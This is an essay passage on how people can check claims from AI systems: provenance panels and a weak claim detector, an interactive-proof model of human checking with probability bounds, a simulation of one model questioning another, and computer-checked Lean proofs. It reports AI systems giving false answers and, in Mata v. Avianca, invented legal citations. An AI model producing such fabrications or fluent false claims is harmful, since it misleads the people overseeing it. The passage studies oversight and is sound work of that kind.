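Zhang and colleagues show readers evidence for the answer itself. A panel beside the text shows how many of its claims have support, such as "5/5", and lists the sources. They call the underlying measure *Provenance Density*. In their experiment, 81 people each read three short summaries, on silk, matcha tea and quantum computing, and rated how factual each one was from 0 to 10. Each person saw one summary without a label, one with a "Made with AI" banner and one with the panel. The researchers had filled some summaries with invented details that sounded scholarly, such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China.

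| | Rating of false summaries | Rating of true summaries | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 |
| Provenance panel | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 |

The banner was the same on true and false summaries, so readers couldn't have used it to tell them apart. Its gap of 1.66 points may come from the topics, because the only false summary with the banner was about quantum computing and the true ones were about silk and matcha. The panel's result has the same weakness, since its only false summary was about matcha. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the topics were not fully balanced.

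The panel was also always correct in this experiment. The researchers set it to show full support for every true summary and none for every false one, so a participant could have judged every summary correctly from the panel alone. The result shows that people will use an accurate signal when they have one, but the researchers describe it as an upper bound.

Their real detector is much weaker. It splits a text into claims, runs a web search for each and looks at the top three results. Each source gets a weight w, which is a score for the website's reputation multiplied by the cube of the share of the claim's keywords that appear in the result. The program also has the language model answer the same question five times and finds P, the share of pairs of answers that contradict each other. The score is

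D = (1 − P) × tanh[ (1/5) × Σ (total w for each claim)^1.2 ],

where the sum runs over the claims and tanh squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on 200 answers, 41 of them false. Its AUC was 0.535, hardly better than guessing. Web evidence alone scored 0.47, slightly worse than chance, because many web pages support popular misconceptions. The contradiction test alone reached 0.60, but it can't catch a mistake that the model makes consistently.

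The formula also favors long texts, because it adds up support over all the claims without dividing by their number. Suppose the five answers agree and each supported claim has one perfect source. A text with nine supported claims and one false claim scores 0.95, while a text with two claims, both supported, scores 0.38. The score would therefore have the same bias as a reader who already tends to believe long answers.

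A rough calculation shows how much the detector's quality matters. Suppose the panel shows either full support or none, and readers respond only to it, giving the same ratings as in the experiment. With an AUC of 0.535, true answers would get full support only seven percentage points more often than false ones, and the gap in ratings between them would shrink from 4.15 points to about 0.3. Readers would then trust the panel too much, as they had the prose. They would also have to wait for it, since the program took an average of 17 seconds on questions about recent events and 26 on others.

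### Accepting only what survives checks

A more demanding remedy is to accept a claim only after it passes checks that a false claim would probably fail. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* works out what this would take. The idea comes from interactive proofs in computer science, in which a weak computer sends queries to a much more powerful, untrusted one.

In the paper's model, the claim stays fixed and the overseer chooses a detail to check. The AI system supplies what she needs, and she carries out the check herself. She rejects the claim at the first failure, accepts it after enough passes, and rejects it if she runs out of time. Two bounds describe how well this works:

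- A false claim passes all n checks with probability at most q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ, where each q is the most that a false claim's chance of passing that check can be.
- A true claim passes them all with probability at least a₁c₁ × a₂c₂ × … × aₙcₙ, where a is the chance that the AI gives an adequate response and c is the chance that the human performs the check correctly.

Suppose that a false claim passes each check at most 70% of the time, that the human performs each check correctly 99% of the time, and that the AI always responds adequately. (The 70% must already allow for the human's mistakes, because a botched check may let a false claim through.)

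| Checks | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.8% | 95.1% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 90.4% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 81.8% |

Every extra check protects against false claims but also gives a true claim another chance to fail by accident. If the AI responds adequately only 98% of the time, the guarantee for a true claim after ten checks falls from 90% to 74%.

The 2.8% is the chance that a false claim is accepted, which is different from the chance that an accepted claim is false. If half of all claims are false, about 3% of the accepted ones will be. If nine in ten are false, the figure could be as high as 22%, so an overseer still needs to know something about the source.

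But she doesn't need to trust the AI's prose. The bound on false claims holds whatever the AI writes, if her checks have the power she thinks they have. Fluency can still do damage through c, since a confusing or very reassuring reply may make her perform a check badly.

The percentages also multiply only if each check would catch a false claim that had passed the earlier ones. On the surgical ward, looking at the patient's legs is a fairly powerful check on the diagnosis of pneumonia, because about half of patients with a clot have a swollen calf. Looking at the same legs ten times is worth little more than looking once. The doctor needs a different test, such as a scan. (Medicine also breaks another of the model's assumptions, which is that a true claim never fails a check performed correctly. Some patients with pneumonia have a swollen calf for other reasons.)

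Good checks can be hard to find even for simple work. In the paper's main example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. A schedule of ten sessions must meet 100 requirements, such as no speaker being needed in two rooms at once. If only one requirement is broken and the organiser checks one at random, she has a 1% chance of picking it. If she performs 90% of checks correctly, she would need 332 random checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5%, and by then she would almost certainly have rejected a good one by mistake. Checking all 100 requirements once would work better.

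A much better check exists for multiplying two large matrices, which are tables of numbers. To test whether A times B equals C, the overseer picks a random column t of zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times t. This takes far less arithmetic than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results will differ at least half the time. A wrong C therefore has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five checks, each with a new random column, if she makes no mistakes.

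Nobody has tested the model on people. In simulations, a smaller language model questioned a larger one without restrictions on its questions, but it had no checks of known power. On one set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's false first answers and 67% of its true ones. On harder questions, it accepted 32% of the false ones and 25% of the true ones. Asking an AI system searching questions is therefore no substitute for checking its claims. Likewise, a critic's objection in a debate helps most when it gives the judge something to check.

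Time also limits the method. Ten five-minute checks take 50 minutes. When an undetected error would take an engineer ten hours to repair, the checks are worthwhile only if she puts the chance of an error above roughly 8%. A rough signal such as a colour could help her decide which changes to check in full.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematicians can have a program check a proof. A person or an AI system writes the proof in the language Lean, in enough detail for the program to verify every step. The program rejects a false step however persuasive the surrounding text is, and the check takes no human attention.

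Suppose a company posts 500 mathematics manuscripts by a new AI model, and 200 of them come with proof code that a computer has checked. The next day it withdraws two of the other 300 because of a plus sign that should have been a minus. The surrounding prose reads equally well with either sign.

Readers of the manuscripts without code have to follow the argument themselves or trust the model. They can infer little from the two withdrawals about how many other errors there are, because a day is not long enough to read hundreds of papers. But a proof without code can still be correct, so a mathematician who dismissed them all would give the model a credibility deficit.

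After a computer has checked a proof, people still have to judge whether the formal statement means the same thing as the original problem. In Lean, for instance, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 when the numbers are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Somebody who forgets this can write a statement that looks like a famous problem but is much easier to prove. Experts have to read the definitions and the statement, but these are usually far shorter than the proof.

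In most other work, a program can check only part of what an overseer needs to know. Software could look up every case that a legal memo cites, and would have caught the invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*. A lawyer would still have to read the cases to see whether they support the memo, and she might skip that step if she saw that every citation had passed the software's check.
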